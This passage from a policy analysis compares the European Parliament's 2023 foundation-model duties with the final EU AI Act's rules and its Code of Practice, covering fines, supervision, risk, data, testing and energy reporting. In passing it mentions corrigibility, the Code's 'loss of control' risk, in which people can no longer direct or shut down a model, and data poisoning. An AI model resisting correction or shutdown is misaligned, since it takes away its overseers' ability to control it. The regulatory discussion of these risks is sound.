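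The July 2023 coalition got much of what it had asked for. Parliament had excluded foundation models from the open-source exemption, but the final Act partly restored it for most of them.

### Fines and supervisors

Parliament proposed several levels of fine, with foundation models on one of the lower ones. A provider that broke Article 28b could be fined up to EUR 10 million or, if it was a company, up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. For prohibited uses of AI, the maximum was EUR 40 million or 7%. Parliament also barred providers from shifting fines onto their customers or suppliers by contract.

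The final Act raises the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models to EUR 15 million or 3% of turnover, again whichever is higher. The increase is 50% for a company of any size, because both the old and new maximums switch from the fixed sum to the percentage at a turnover of EUR 500 million. The final Act also lets the Commission fine a provider that withholds information or refuses access to its model.

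The supervisors changed more than the size of the fines. Parliament's June 2023 text left investigations and fines to the national authorities. Its independent AI Office was to sit in Brussels under a board on which each country's authority had one vote. The Office could coordinate joint investigations of suspected breaches likely to affect at least 45 million people in more than one country, but under Article 66a "investigation powers shall remain within the competence of the national supervisory authorities". A company whose model was on sale across the EU might have faced 27 authorities, each with its own view of what "appropriate" testing meant, and the smaller ones would have struggled to hire anyone able to check.

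Today the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through the AI Office. In its November note, the Presidency told the governments that rules for models "would require a new more centralised system". The case for this is strong because there are few providers and few people qualified to examine their models. But the EU gave up the independence Parliament wanted for the Office. The Commission also promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade with the United States, where many of the largest providers are based. Officials who answer to it may feel pressure that Parliament's Office was meant to withstand.

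### Three providers

Three invented companies, each training a language model, illustrate the effects of the changes. Their models' training compute is estimated with a common rule of thumb, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data.

A university spin-off trains a model with 3 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.4 × 10^23 operations (6 × (3 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12)). The spin-off publishes the model free of charge under a standard open-source licence.

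A mid-sized company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.2 × 10^24 operations. It keeps the model on its own servers and sells access to 15,000 businesses in the EU. Its turnover is EUR 200 million.

A frontier developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and also sells access to it. Its turnover is EUR 20 billion.

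| | University spin-off | Mid-sized company | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| June text | All of Article 28b | All of Article 28b | All of Article 28b |
| 28 November 2023 | Basic duties, including model evaluation | Upper tier, because of its business users | Upper tier, because of compute |
| 6 December 2023 | Copyright policy and training summary | Basic duties, without model evaluation | Upper tier |
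| Final Act | Copyright policy and training-content summary | Those two, plus documentation for the AI Office and for downstream providers | All of these, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Highest fine, June text | EUR 10 million | EUR 10 million | EUR 400 million |
| Highest fine, final Act | EUR 15 million | EUR 15 million | EUR 600 million |

Under the Parliament's June 2023 text, the spin-off would have owed the same eleven duties as the frontier developer, from risk reduction to energy logging. It now owes two, along with a general duty to cooperate with the Commission. Small choices could have changed this. If it had trained on half as much data, it would have used about 7 × 10^22 operations, and the Commission would normally not count the model as general-purpose. If it had banned commercial use in its licence, it would have lost the open-source exception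 and owed the same documentation as the mid-sized company.

Frontier developers have lost the fewest of their Article 28b duties. They still have to test their models and reduce the risks, although that work now focuses on systemic risks. They must also report incidents, which Article 28b did not require.

The negotiations changed the mid-sized company's position most. For eight days at the end of 2023, a draft rule would have put it in the upper tier because it had 15,000 business customers, but the drafters then removed that rule. The Commission could still designate its model as upper-tier because of those customers. The company would then have the same duties as the frontier developer, and would have to wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider.

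## What did Parliament require on risk, data and testing, and what remains?

Point (a) would have required all three hypothetical companies to reduce their models' risks, and point (c) would have required them to test the models. Under the final Act, only the frontier developer still has to do both. Point (b) would have barred providers from using unchecked data, but the final Act only requires them to describe their checks.

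### Risks

Point (a) required a provider to "demonstrate" that it had identified and reduced the "reasonably foreseeable risks" its model posed to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. A provider that had made its model safe but kept no evidence of how it had done so would therefore have broken the rule.

The Commission had listed risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in its rules for high-risk systems. Parliament added risks to the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and applied the longer list to foundation models too. The added risks are harder to assess. A company can check whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but there is no agreed way to measure how much a language model endangers the rule of law, or to decide when its maker has reduced the danger enough.

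The words "reasonably foreseeable" limited the risks a provider had to consider. Product safety law uses the same phrase to make manufacturers consider likely misuse as well as intended use. Nobody can list every use of a general model, but Bruegel points out that providers usually know some of the ways it can go wrong. Its example is that OpenAI knew GPT-4's training data favoured English, because over 60 per cent of websites are in English. OpenAI could therefore have foreseen poorer results in other languages without knowing what people would build with the model.

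Parliament's text required providers to do this work "prior and throughout development". Before training there is no model to test, so a provider would have had to examine its plans, such as which languages and subjects the data would cover. After development, it would have had to document the "remaining non-mitigable risks".

Read strictly, that phrase covers only risks that nobody could reduce, so a provider might have left out a risk that it could have reduced but found too expensive to deal with. The April version of the EU database entry, in *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, was better worded. It required the provider to list its "non-mitigated risks" and explain why it could not mitigate them.

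Point (a) also contained no rule requiring a provider to withhold a model. Parliament did include such a rule for organisations using high-risk systems. Under its Article 29a, an organisation that could not find a detailed plan for reducing the harm to people's rights could not use the system. The Commission's proposal required makers of high-risk systems to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, while a foundation model provider only had to record the remaining risk. Point (c) separately required an "appropriate" level of safety, so an authority could perhaps have objected to a dangerous model under that point.

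#### Independent experts

In the April draft, providers had to involve independent experts in the risk work and the testing. By June the drafters had changed this to "appropriate methods such as with the involvement of independent experts" in point (a), and had made a similar change in point (c). Independent experts were now only an example of an appropriate method, so a provider that used only its own staff could have argued that it complied.

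Some readers missed the change or gave it little weight. Bruegel described the support of independent experts as mandatory under Parliament's proposal. *Expert Testimony on Generative AI* (Hacker, 2023), a law professor's paper for a hearing in the German parliament, also described it as mandatory, with the experts verifying the test results.

The wording is most likely softer because methods for outside audits were still immature, which was the reason Parliament gave for not requiring certification. Members noted that the industry was developing partial substitutes, including model evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Bruegel also thought qualified experts were scarce, and suggested drawing on researchers and civil society groups. A strict requirement on every provider, including university spin-offs, would have needed more experts than existed.

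### Data

Point (b) required a provider to "process and incorporate only datasets that are subject to appropriate data governance measures". These measures had to include examining whether the sources were suitable and whether the data was biased, and mitigating any problems.

This rule concerned procedure. For high-risk systems, Parliament set a standard for the data itself, which had to be relevant, representative, checked for errors and as complete as possible "in view of the intended purpose". A foundation model has no intended purpose against which to measure completeness, so Parliament required providers to check their sources without saying what the sources should be suitable for.

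Kutterer mentions the discovery in 2023 of hundreds of exploitative images of children in a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. Because of the word "only" in point (b), a company that downloaded such a dataset without examining where it came from would have broken the rule, whether or not its model ever produced anything unlawful. A company can't check billions of images one by one, but it can find out how the collector gathered and filtered them.

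Hacker, who criticised much of Article 28b, approved of this duty and noted that it matched what he and his co-authors had proposed.

The negotiators turned Parliament's data duty into a documentation requirement. By 6 December 2023, the annex on technical documentation in *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* required providers to describe the type and origin of the data and how they obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it. The item also covered, "where applicable", any steps they took to spot unsuitable sources and bias. Annex XI of the final Act contains the same item.

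The final Act still refers to suitability and bias, as Parliament's text did, but a provider only has to describe its checks and doesn't have to make any. If it made none, it can say so, and it doesn't have to mitigate any bias it finds. The provider must give the description to the AI Office and national authorities on request, but the separate list of information for downstream companies leaves out the detection of unsuitable sources and bias. So the company with the exam-marking tool, which has to answer for biased marks, has no right under that list to learn whether its supplier looked for bias. Providers of open-source models outside the upper tier don't have to write the description at all.

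### Testing

Point (c) required providers to design a model so that it achieved "appropriate levels" of six qualities throughout its lifecycle. Parliament did not define these qualities, so the table gives their usual meanings.

| Quality | Meaning | Accepted measure in 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well the model does the tasks people give it | Yes, many benchmarks | No required level; upper tier must evaluate |
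| Predictability | How well people can foresee what the model will do with new inputs | Partial | Nothing |
| Interpretability | How well people can work out why the model gave an answer | No | Nothing |
| Corrigibility | How reliably people can correct the model or shut it down | No | Nothing |
| Safety | How unlikely the model is to cause serious harm | Partial, for particular harms | Upper tier must reduce systemic risks |
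| Cybersecurity | How well the model resists theft, tampering and manipulation | Yes for servers and networks, partial for the model | Upper tier must ensure an "adequate" level |

The best-known attempt to measure language models broadly was Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). Kutterer lists its seven metrics as accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Accuracy measures performance. Calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and robustness (whether its answers survive small changes in the question) relate to predictability, and bias and toxicity cover part of safety. None of the seven measures interpretability or corrigibility. Kutterer adds that even these benchmarks were costly, that researchers struggled to get access to the models, and that results in language depend heavily on context.

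Parliament excluded narrower models from Article 28b because of their "greater interpretability", so it plainly thought that foundation models were hard to interpret. Yet it required foundation models to be interpretable to an appropriate degree. Nobody in 2023 could explain in any detail how a large language model reached its answers, so an "appropriate" degree must have been either very low or beyond what any provider could achieve.

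Corrigibility, an unusual word in legislation, comes from AI safety research, where it describes a system that does not resist when its developers try to correct it, change its goals or switch it off. Parliament may have meant only that developers should be able to fix faults. For high-risk systems, it specified a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state, but it specified no equivalent for foundation models.

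Parliament gave clearer guidance on cybersecurity. Its rules for high-risk systems listed attacks specific to AI, including data poisoning, where an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, and inputs crafted to make a model fail. A foundation model provider could have used that list.

Parliament also left the timing of the tests unclear. A model had to maintain the six levels "throughout its lifecycle", but the testing Parliament described took place "during conceptualisation, design, and development". A provider that stopped testing on release day would have met the second requirement but might have breached the first. A provider of an open model can't maintain any level in copies that other people have changed.

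### Was it too vague to follow?

Hacker objected most to point (a). He called it "tantamount to classifying foundation models as high-risk per se", although Parliament had said in its preamble that the models were not high-risk. He thought most uses of the models were harmless, so providers would spend their effort on hypothetical risks. He wanted companies to assess risk at the product level, where they know who will use the product and for what. For the models themselves, he proposed existing law on data protection, discrimination and liability, along with rules on transparency, content moderation and sustainability.

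Under Article 28b, a foundation model provider, like the maker of a high-risk system, would have had to manage risks, govern its data, write documentation, run a quality management system and register its model in a public database. But it would not have needed outside certification or a finding that the remaining risk was acceptable.

His argument about hypothetical risks works well for some harms and badly for others. The company that makes the exam-marking tool can try it on real essays, while the model's developer would have to guess that anyone might use the model for marking. But a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent can do so in every product built on it, and the developer is the one who can find that out before release. The skew towards English also carries over into those products, and the developer can find it before release too. By now it is clear that some serious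 risks are visible in a model before anyone has built on it, and the disagreement is over how many.

Stability AI's *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*, a position paper from the company behind Stable Diffusion, proposed a way to act on Hacker's idea. Article 28b would apply only to models used, or intended for use, in a high-risk system. Open models released for other purposes would have to follow only the Act's general principles, such as human oversight and technical robustness, on a best-efforts basis. But developers who publish a model can't know who will use it. If a stranger built a high-risk tool, such as one for marking exams, on a volunteer's model, the volunteer could have become subject to all the duties in Article 28b when it was too late to carry out most of them.

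Bruegel considered the duties positive steps but thought they "lack detail and clarity" and would rely heavily on standards, benchmarks and guidelines. It wanted all providers to identify risks and test their models, with lighter procedures for the less important ones.

Parliament planned to supply the missing detail through guidance and standards. Providers had to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and an accompanying Article 58a required the AI Office and Europe's benchmarking authorities to develop "cost-effective guidance and capabilities" for measuring foundation models. The Commission was to request the first standards within two months of the law's entry into force and could issue its own specifications where no standards existed.

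Duties tied to the state of the art get stricter as methods improve, whereas a number written into the law in 2023 would be outdated by now. A provider would have had to do very little on interpretability at first, and more as researchers learned how models work internally. The weakness was the period before standards were published. Point (d), on energy, did not require providers to apply standards until then, but points (a) to (c) had no such delay, so providers would have risked fines for missing levels that nobody had set. That period could have been long. European standards bodies were late with the standards for high-risk systems, which is one reason the EU postponed the duties for those systems in 2026.

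Point (a) was poorly drafted. The April version referred to analysis "that ensure" the identification of risks. A later version read "demonstrate [...] that the identification, the reduction and mitigation" of risks, with no verb to complete the clause. The June text fixed the grammar by dropping "that", but kept the clumsy "with appropriate methods such as with". Lawyers would have had to argue over these words, and Parliament's text never went through the months of revision that the Council's did.

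### What the negotiators kept

The text of 28 November 2023, circulated by the Council of the EU, still required every provider to evaluate its model. The draft of 6 December kept that duty only for the upper tier. The new standard, "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", kept Parliament's reference to the state of the art but dropped the six qualities.

The final Act divides what is left among three points of Article 55(1):

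- Point (a): evaluate the model by standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks.
- Point (b): assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, that may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.
- Point (d): ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

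The November version of point (b) applied only once the model was on the market. The December draft added "development", which restored part of Parliament's idea that a provider should consider risk before and during training. This is useful because a company can lose control of a model, or have it stolen, before putting it on the market.

The duty to evaluate now applies only to providers in the upper tier, yet every provider that has to write technical documentation must include "the results of its evaluation". The mid-sized company from the previous section therefore has to report its test results if it has any. It probably does, since customers want to see benchmark scores, but the law doesn't specify which tests to run or how good the results must be.

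The final Act shifted the balance towards disclosure. *Foundation Models and the EU AI Act* finds that it contains 31 requirements for foundation model developers, of which 87% are disclosures. Most of the other four or so are presumably the duties to evaluate, mitigate and secure in Article 55. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, adds that most of the disclosures go to authorities and downstream companies and usually contain the same information for both.

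### From foreseeable risks to systemic risks

Upper-tier providers must look for a narrower set of risks than Parliament would have required of all foundation model providers. Article 3(65) of the final Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain.

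The negotiators wrote the definition of systemic risk quickly. Their November draft named national security, public policy and public health, and they added fundamental rights on 6 December. The November draft also required both wide reach and harmful effects, but under the final wording either can be enough.

The International Bar Association calls the definition "somewhat tautological", and Kutterer makes a similar complaint. Systemic risks are those specific to high-impact capabilities, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider cannot tell from either definition which risks to look for. Kutterer noted that developers had already seen, in smaller models, most of the risks that OpenAI published for GPT-4, among them bias, disinformation, invasion of privacy and help with weapons. If "specific to" means that only advanced models pose the risk,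 most of these risks would not count as systemic, even where a larger model makes the harm much worse.

A looser reading is more plausible, because the negotiators gave discriminatory content, disinformation and threats to democratic processes as examples of systemic risk in the preamble to the December draft, and small models can produce all of these. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty rather than resolving it, by making systemic risk a flexible legal category.

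On either reading, several of Parliament's harms fall at least partly outside:

- **Environment.** The definition does not name it. A provider could count severe environmental damage as harm to society as a whole, but no longer has to treat the environment as a subject of its own.
- **Democracy and the rule of law.** Democratic processes appear in the preamble. The rule of law is in neither place.
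- **Health.** Parliament protected health, and the Act protects "public health". A chatbot that gives one patient dangerous advice was a foreseeable risk in the June text. Today the question is whether such advice could do damage on a large scale.
- **Fundamental rights.** These are still on the list, but the violation has to be specific to advanced capabilities and able to spread.

The larger gap is that providers of models below the upper tier have no duty to reduce any of these harms. Suppose the exam-marking company builds its tool on the mid-sized company's model, and the model marks down essays by pupils who write in a second language. Under the June text, this would have been a foreseeable risk to fundamental rights, and the model's provider would have had to look for it and reduce it. Under the final Act, only the toolmaker has to do so, as the provider of a high-risk system, and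 the 2026 postponement delayed its duties until December 2027.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 contains almost as little detail as Article 28b did. Most of the detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice's safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* sets out the sequence. Before release, a company writes a framework that covers the risks it will look for, what will trigger an evaluation, how it will respond and who is responsible. It then identifies risks, partly by consulting experts inside and outside the company, and analyses them with simulations and adversarial tests. Before it goes on with development or releases the model, it has to decide whether the risks are acceptable.

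Article 28b did not include that last step, so a provider could document a serious remaining risk and still release the model. But the company sets the levels at which a risk becomes unacceptable, and some companies have so far described them with words like "severe" that nobody can measure.

The Code also avoids the circular definition by naming four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, offensive hacking, and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to the environment. The four would have been a decent guide for Parliament, although they leave out everyday bias, one of the risks it cared about most.

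The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That ability is very close to what safety researchers call corrigibility. Corrigibility looked like the strangest quality in Parliament's list, and it has come back in a different form. Parliament would have required every model to reach a certain level of it, whereas the Code requires a handful of companies to test for the danger of losing it. Interpretability has not come back in the same way.

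The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also partly addresses Hacker's complaint that Parliament looked at the model and ignored its use. Signatories recognise that they should consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the software into which others may build the model and the computing power available when it runs. These matter because a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous when it can run programs and has hours to work on a problem. Signatories also treat evaluation as a task for the model's whole lifecycle, which removes the mismatch in point (c).

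Signatories must protect a model's parameters from outside attackers and their own staff until they publish the parameters or securely delete them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can already download, since a thief would gain nothing. Bruegel had wanted only the largest providers to spend heavily on security, and had warned that employees might take bribes for access.

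#### Outside evaluators return

The Code is stricter than the June text on independent experts. A signatory must have qualified outside evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. The signatory can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as an existing reference model, or if the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

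This requirement is closer to the April draft, which required independent experts outright, than to the text Parliament voted for, which mentioned them only as an example. It is also more workable than the April rule, because it covers a small number of companies that can afford the evaluators. However, it is in a voluntary code. Article 55 doesn't mention outside testers, and a company that hasn't signed the code can try to show the Commission that it complies without them.

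Under Article 92 of the final Act, however, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has received is insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to do the work, and the provider has to give them access to the model. Parliament would have had the provider choose the experts.

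## What did Parliament require on energy, and what remains?

Paragraph 2(d) would have required providers to design foundation models so that they used less energy and their consumption could be measured. The final Act does not require providers to reduce energy use, but those outside the open-source exception must record how much energy their model consumed, or an estimate, and give the figure to the authorities on request.

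### A late addition

The draft of 14 April 2023, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, required providers to reduce risks to the environment, among others, but had no paragraph on energy. One first appeared in the European Parliament's *AI Act Changes following EP political compromise 2 May 2023* (2023), a working document that followed the political groups' deal. The same document contains a new article on high-risk systems in almost identical words, so the drafters probably wrote the rule for those systems and copied it into Article 28b. That would explain why Article 28b, which covers models, refers to "the overall efficiency of the system".

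The drafters also added a sentence that suspended the obligation until the European standards bodies had published harmonised standards. In May this sentence came at the end of the paragraph and seemed to suspend all of it. The text Parliament adopted in June put it between the duty to reduce consumption and the duty to make consumption measurable, so only the first duty had to wait.

### The two duties

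Under the first duty, a provider had to design and develop its model "making use of applicable standards to reduce energy use, resource use and waste". Parliament set no target, so a company could have used ten times as much electricity to train a model as it had for its last one and still complied, provided it followed the standards.

The second duty required models to have "capabilities enabling the measurement and logging" of energy and resource consumption. They had to cover other environmental effects only "where technically feasible". A model is a file of numbers that uses no electricity until somebody runs it on a server, so the wording suits a machine better than a model. The frontier developer from the earlier example could have met the duty by metering its own servers. The university spin-off gives its model away and has no access to the computers that run the copies, so it could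 at most have published logging software or instructions with the model.

Parliament also did not explicitly require anyone to take the readings. A court might have inferred that duty, since the ability to measure energy use is of little value if nobody uses it. But paragraph 2(d) did not mention publishing the logs or sending them to an authority, and the database entry drafted in April covered computing power and training time but not energy. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated systems, therefore slightly overstated the duty when it wrote in its *Magazine #3* (2023) that the Act could require companies "to measure and disclose" environmental impact.

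### Waiting for the standards

Suspending the duty to reduce consumption until standards existed was sensible drafting, because a duty to follow standards means little without them. But the duty would probably still be on hold. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, states that the standards bodies have not yet delivered the energy standards the Commission requested under the final Act. Standards for the other duties on general-purpose models are further off. *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, from the regulatory news service MLex, reports that the Commission is delaying them to test the Code of Practice first.

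The final Act requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", which leaves it more room to wait than Parliament's two-month deadline. But even a prompt request doesn't guarantee that standards will arrive on time, as the late standards for high-risk systems showed.

The Commission's power to issue its own specifications might not have helped, because the suspension referred only to the standards in Article 40. On a literal reading, a Commission specification would not have started the duty, however long the standards bodies took. *The EU AI Act and environmental protection* (Heinrich Böll Foundation, 2024), a commentary on the final text, points out that many members of those bodies come from companies. Some of the firms that owed the duty could therefore have influenced when it began, which is a design flaw whether or not any would have done so.

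### How the duty became a figure

The lists of providers' duties in the draft of 28 November 2023 did not mention energy. In the covering note circulated by the Council of the EU, the Presidency asked governments whether they could accept "some limited additions" to the future codes of practice on measuring energy consumption. The additions would have applied only to models with systemic risk and through a voluntary code. Presumably the Presidency asked because Parliament's negotiators were still pressing for provisions on energy.

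Eight days later, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* required providers in the upper tier to "keep track of, document and report" their models' known or estimated energy consumption. Its annex on technical documentation required the same figure from every provider that had to write such documentation.

A provider that didn't know the figure could estimate it from the computing resources it had used, and one in the upper tier could also do so "as long as no standard available". Parliament had suspended its duty to reduce consumption until a standard existed, whereas the December drafters made their duty apply at once and let providers estimate in the meantime. This was the better way to handle a missing standard, although their duty was much smaller.

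The upper-tier duty then disappeared, and Article 55 of the final Act does not mention energy. The documentation requirement survived as point 2(e) of *Annex XI*, which covers the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". Providers can still base the figure on computing resources if the consumption is unknown. Frontier developers therefore have to document the same figure as mid-sized companies. Neither has to track consumption during training, and both can estimate it afterwards.

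The other provisions on energy mostly give tasks to the Commission and other public bodies:

| Provision | Who acts | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Annex XI, point 2(e) | Provider | Records the model's known or estimated energy consumption |
| Article 53(5) | Commission, if it chooses | Methods for measuring and calculating that figure |
| Article 40(2) | Commission requests, standards bodies write | Standards on energy-efficient development of general-purpose models |
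| Article 95(2)(b) | AI Office and member states encourage | Voluntary codes of conduct on environmental sustainability |
| Article 112(6) | Commission, by 2 August 2028 and every four years after | Report on progress with the standards and the need for further measures |

Article 53(5) matters most in the short run. It allows the Commission to adopt delegated acts to make the documentation "comparable and verifiable". Delegated acts are secondary laws that take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, the Commission still does not have to adopt them.

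Under Article 40(2), standards for high-risk systems should address energy and other resources over the whole lifecycle. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only energy-efficient development, which leaves out water and everything that happens after release.

A duty to reduce consumption might return only through the report under Article 112. The December draft required the Commission to assess the need for "further measures or actions", and the European Commission's *Article 112* page shows that the final text adds "including binding measures or actions". This review resembles an EPP proposal in the May 2023 working document, under which the Commission would set a common method of measurement, collect baseline data and then decide whether to regulate further. On energy, the final Act is closer to that proposal than to paragraph 2(d).

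### Three estimates for one model

Suppose the mid-sized company never metered its training run, which took about 4.2 × 10^24 operations. If each of its chips can perform 10^15 operations a second, and training used 40% of that capacity on average, the run took 4.2 × 10^24 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) seconds of chip time, or about 2.9 million chip-hours. If each chip draws 0.7 kilowatts, the chips used about 2 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

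The servers that hold the chips also power processors, memory and fans. If a server draws 1.3 kilowatts for each chip it holds, the total rises to 3.8 GWh. Cooling the building takes more energy. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024) gives a 2023 global average of 1.58 for power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a data centre's total energy to the energy its computing equipment uses. Multiplying by 1.58 brings the estimate to 6 GWh.

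The company could defend any of the three figures as the "estimated energy consumption of the model", although the highest is three times the lowest. A different assumption about how heavily the chips were used would change all three. Until the Commission sets a method, differences between two providers' figures may reflect their accounting more than their models.

### What the figure leaves out

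The most disputed gap is inference, the energy a model uses each time it answers a request. Ebert and colleagues explain that a single inference usually takes little energy compared with training, but inferences are far more numerous. If the mid-sized company's 15,000 business customers each send 10,000 requests a day, and each request takes an assumed 0.3 watt-hours, the model uses 45 megawatt-hours a day. At that rate, the total energy used for inference would exceed the 3.8 GWh used for training in about twelve weeks.

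It is unclear whether Annex XI covers energy used after training. The energy figure appears in a list about the model and "the process for the development", and a provider that lacks the figure may rely on computing resources instead, which the preceding point describes as those "used to train the model". Both details suggest that the annex covers only training. However, the point on energy omits "to train" and refers only to consumption "of the model".

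Commentators disagree on whether the Act's documentation duty covers energy used after training. *The EU AI Act and environmental protection* treats everything after the training phase as undocumented, and *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) calls the missing inference figure a "problematic loophole". Ebert and colleagues accept that the Act leaves inference unaddressed but propose an interpretation that would include it. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the law as covering training and operations. The narrow reading fits the text slightly better, but a cautious provider would document both training and inference. The Commission could settle the matter without a new law, because Article 53(6) lets it amend Annex XI in response to technological developments.

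Fine-tuning can fall outside the documentation duty too. Ebert and colleagues cite measurements showing that fine-tuning BLOOMZ-7B, an open language model, took 7,571 kilowatt-hours, about 15% of the 51,686 used in its original training. A separate company that used 15% of the original computation would be well below the one-third threshold at which the Commission treats a modifier as a provider, so nobody would have to document the fine-tuning energy.

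Water, minerals and electronic waste are missing altogether, although Parliament's wording would have covered them at least in part. The Böll commentary describes a case in Cerrillos, Chile, where Google planned a data centre that would have used about 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day in a region with severe droughts. Residents had to go to court for information about the project, and a second ruling suspended construction. A figure for each model would not have shown how much water that data centre needed, so the case supports disclosure by data centres.

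The public doesn't see the energy figure either, because the authorities that receive it must keep it confidential. The list of information for downstream companies doesn't include energy, so the company with the exam-marking tool can't use the Act to compare the energy efficiency of two suppliers' models. The open-source exception means the university spin-off doesn't have to produce a figure for anyone.

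### The case for asking so little

Critics of Parliament's text argued in 2023 that measuring environmental impact was too complicated and would burden smaller companies most. AlgorithmWatch replied that easy-to-use methods already existed for energy, emissions and water. Öko-Institut's *The European Parliaments amendments to the AI Act*, a policy paper from a German environmental research institute, called the duties to quantify, log and minimise consumption "reasonable and feasible" and said the methods were established or in sight.

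The defenders were right that energy could be measured, since a company that rents or owns servers gets a bill. Their claim was weaker if they meant that the results would be comparable, as the three estimates for one training run show. To make results comparable, though, somebody only has to choose where to measure. Ebert and colleagues recommend measuring the total for all the servers involved. EU rules for data centres measure further upstream, at the uninterruptible power supply, partly because operators who rent out space have no access to their customers' machines.

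Trade secrets are a better reason for caution. Anyone who knows how much electricity a training run used, and on what hardware, can estimate how much computation it took, which labs keep confidential. Energy use per request would give competitors a clue about a provider's costs. These concerns justify some confidentiality, but they don't explain why the public gets no energy information, since a rating or a rounded figure would reveal much less.

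One could also argue for regulating data centres rather than models. Since 2024, data centres in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment have had to report their energy and water use, waste heat and share of renewable energy every year. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 went further by setting efficiency targets and requiring operators to tell customers each year how much energy their equipment had used, which a provider on rented servers would need to know for Annex XI. Targets for data centres would reduce consumption whatever the servers were doing, but EU rules don't apply to a data centre in Texas, and a report on a whole data centre doesn't show which model used the power.

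Few outside industry defend relying on voluntary measures for the rest. Tech Policy Press' *Hope* calls the Act's environmental measures "limited and inadequate", and the Böll commentary doubts that codes of conduct will achieve much, given the poor record of the EU's earlier code on disinformation. Ebert and colleagues want the Act's mandatory risk assessments to cover environmental concerns, and they want binding efficiency and renewable energy targets for EU data centres. Philipp Hacker, one of the colleagues, had already called in 2023 for sustainability rules for models.

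### Measuring since 2025

Standards bodies outside the EU process have started to publish methods for assessing AI's environmental impact. In 2025 BSI, the British standards body, issued a technical report with formulae for the carbon footprint of AI systems, and the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, published *Measuring what matters* (2025) on the same subject. According to the ITU report's foreword, data centres' electricity use rose 12% a year between 2017 and 2023, four times as fast as electricity use as a whole. Following these methods does not give a provider the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard.

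Arcep (2025), the French telecoms regulator, told the Commission that November that it wanted a common method based on life cycle assessment, which counts impacts from manufacture to disposal. Under its proposal, the largest providers would then have to disclose their models' impacts using that method, so that people could compare them. Such a rule would resemble the upper-tier duty that negotiators dropped in December 2023.

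The Commission began asking for data in April 2026. Until 15 May, it consulted developers, deployers and their suppliers on how to measure AI's energy use and emissions. The consultation is part of a study meant to support the Act's energy provisions and a possible energy label. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the work covers inference as well as training, and the Commission thinks it needs data on computing resources, electricity and hardware. Respondents answered anonymously, and the AI Office will publish only aggregated results.

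An energy-efficiency label would give the public information that, under Annex XI, providers share only with officials. But MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Commission lacks a legal basis for one under the AI Act. It would have to propose new legislation or persuade providers to take part voluntarily. Some providers might agree to do so. Mistral AI, whose leaders signed the 2023 letter against Parliament's text, published an article in July 2025 about its "contribution to a global environmental standard for AI".

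Researchers have meanwhile concentrated on inference. *TokWatt* (2026) is an open database of inference energy, from chat answers to agents, that lists which equipment each measurement counts. *VERA* (2026) describes a dashboard for organisations that use language models, which records the energy used by each evaluation they run on their own hardware and the measurement method. An organisation that runs an open-weight model can measure its inference energy, but it may have no way to observe how much energy training used.

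*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) warns against figures like the 0.3 watt-hours in the example above, because inference energy varies substantially with the model, the task and the hardware. The paper recommends that frontier providers routinely disclose task-specific figures that outsiders can verify, perhaps summarised as a rating of one to five stars. It also notes that independent measurement is much easier for openly available models than for proprietary ones. The public therefore loses little information about inference energy through the open-source exception. Figures for closed models are harder to obtain, and the Act lets officials see whatever estimate the provider has made but requires them to keep it confidential.

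## What did Parliament require on documentation and registration, and what remains?

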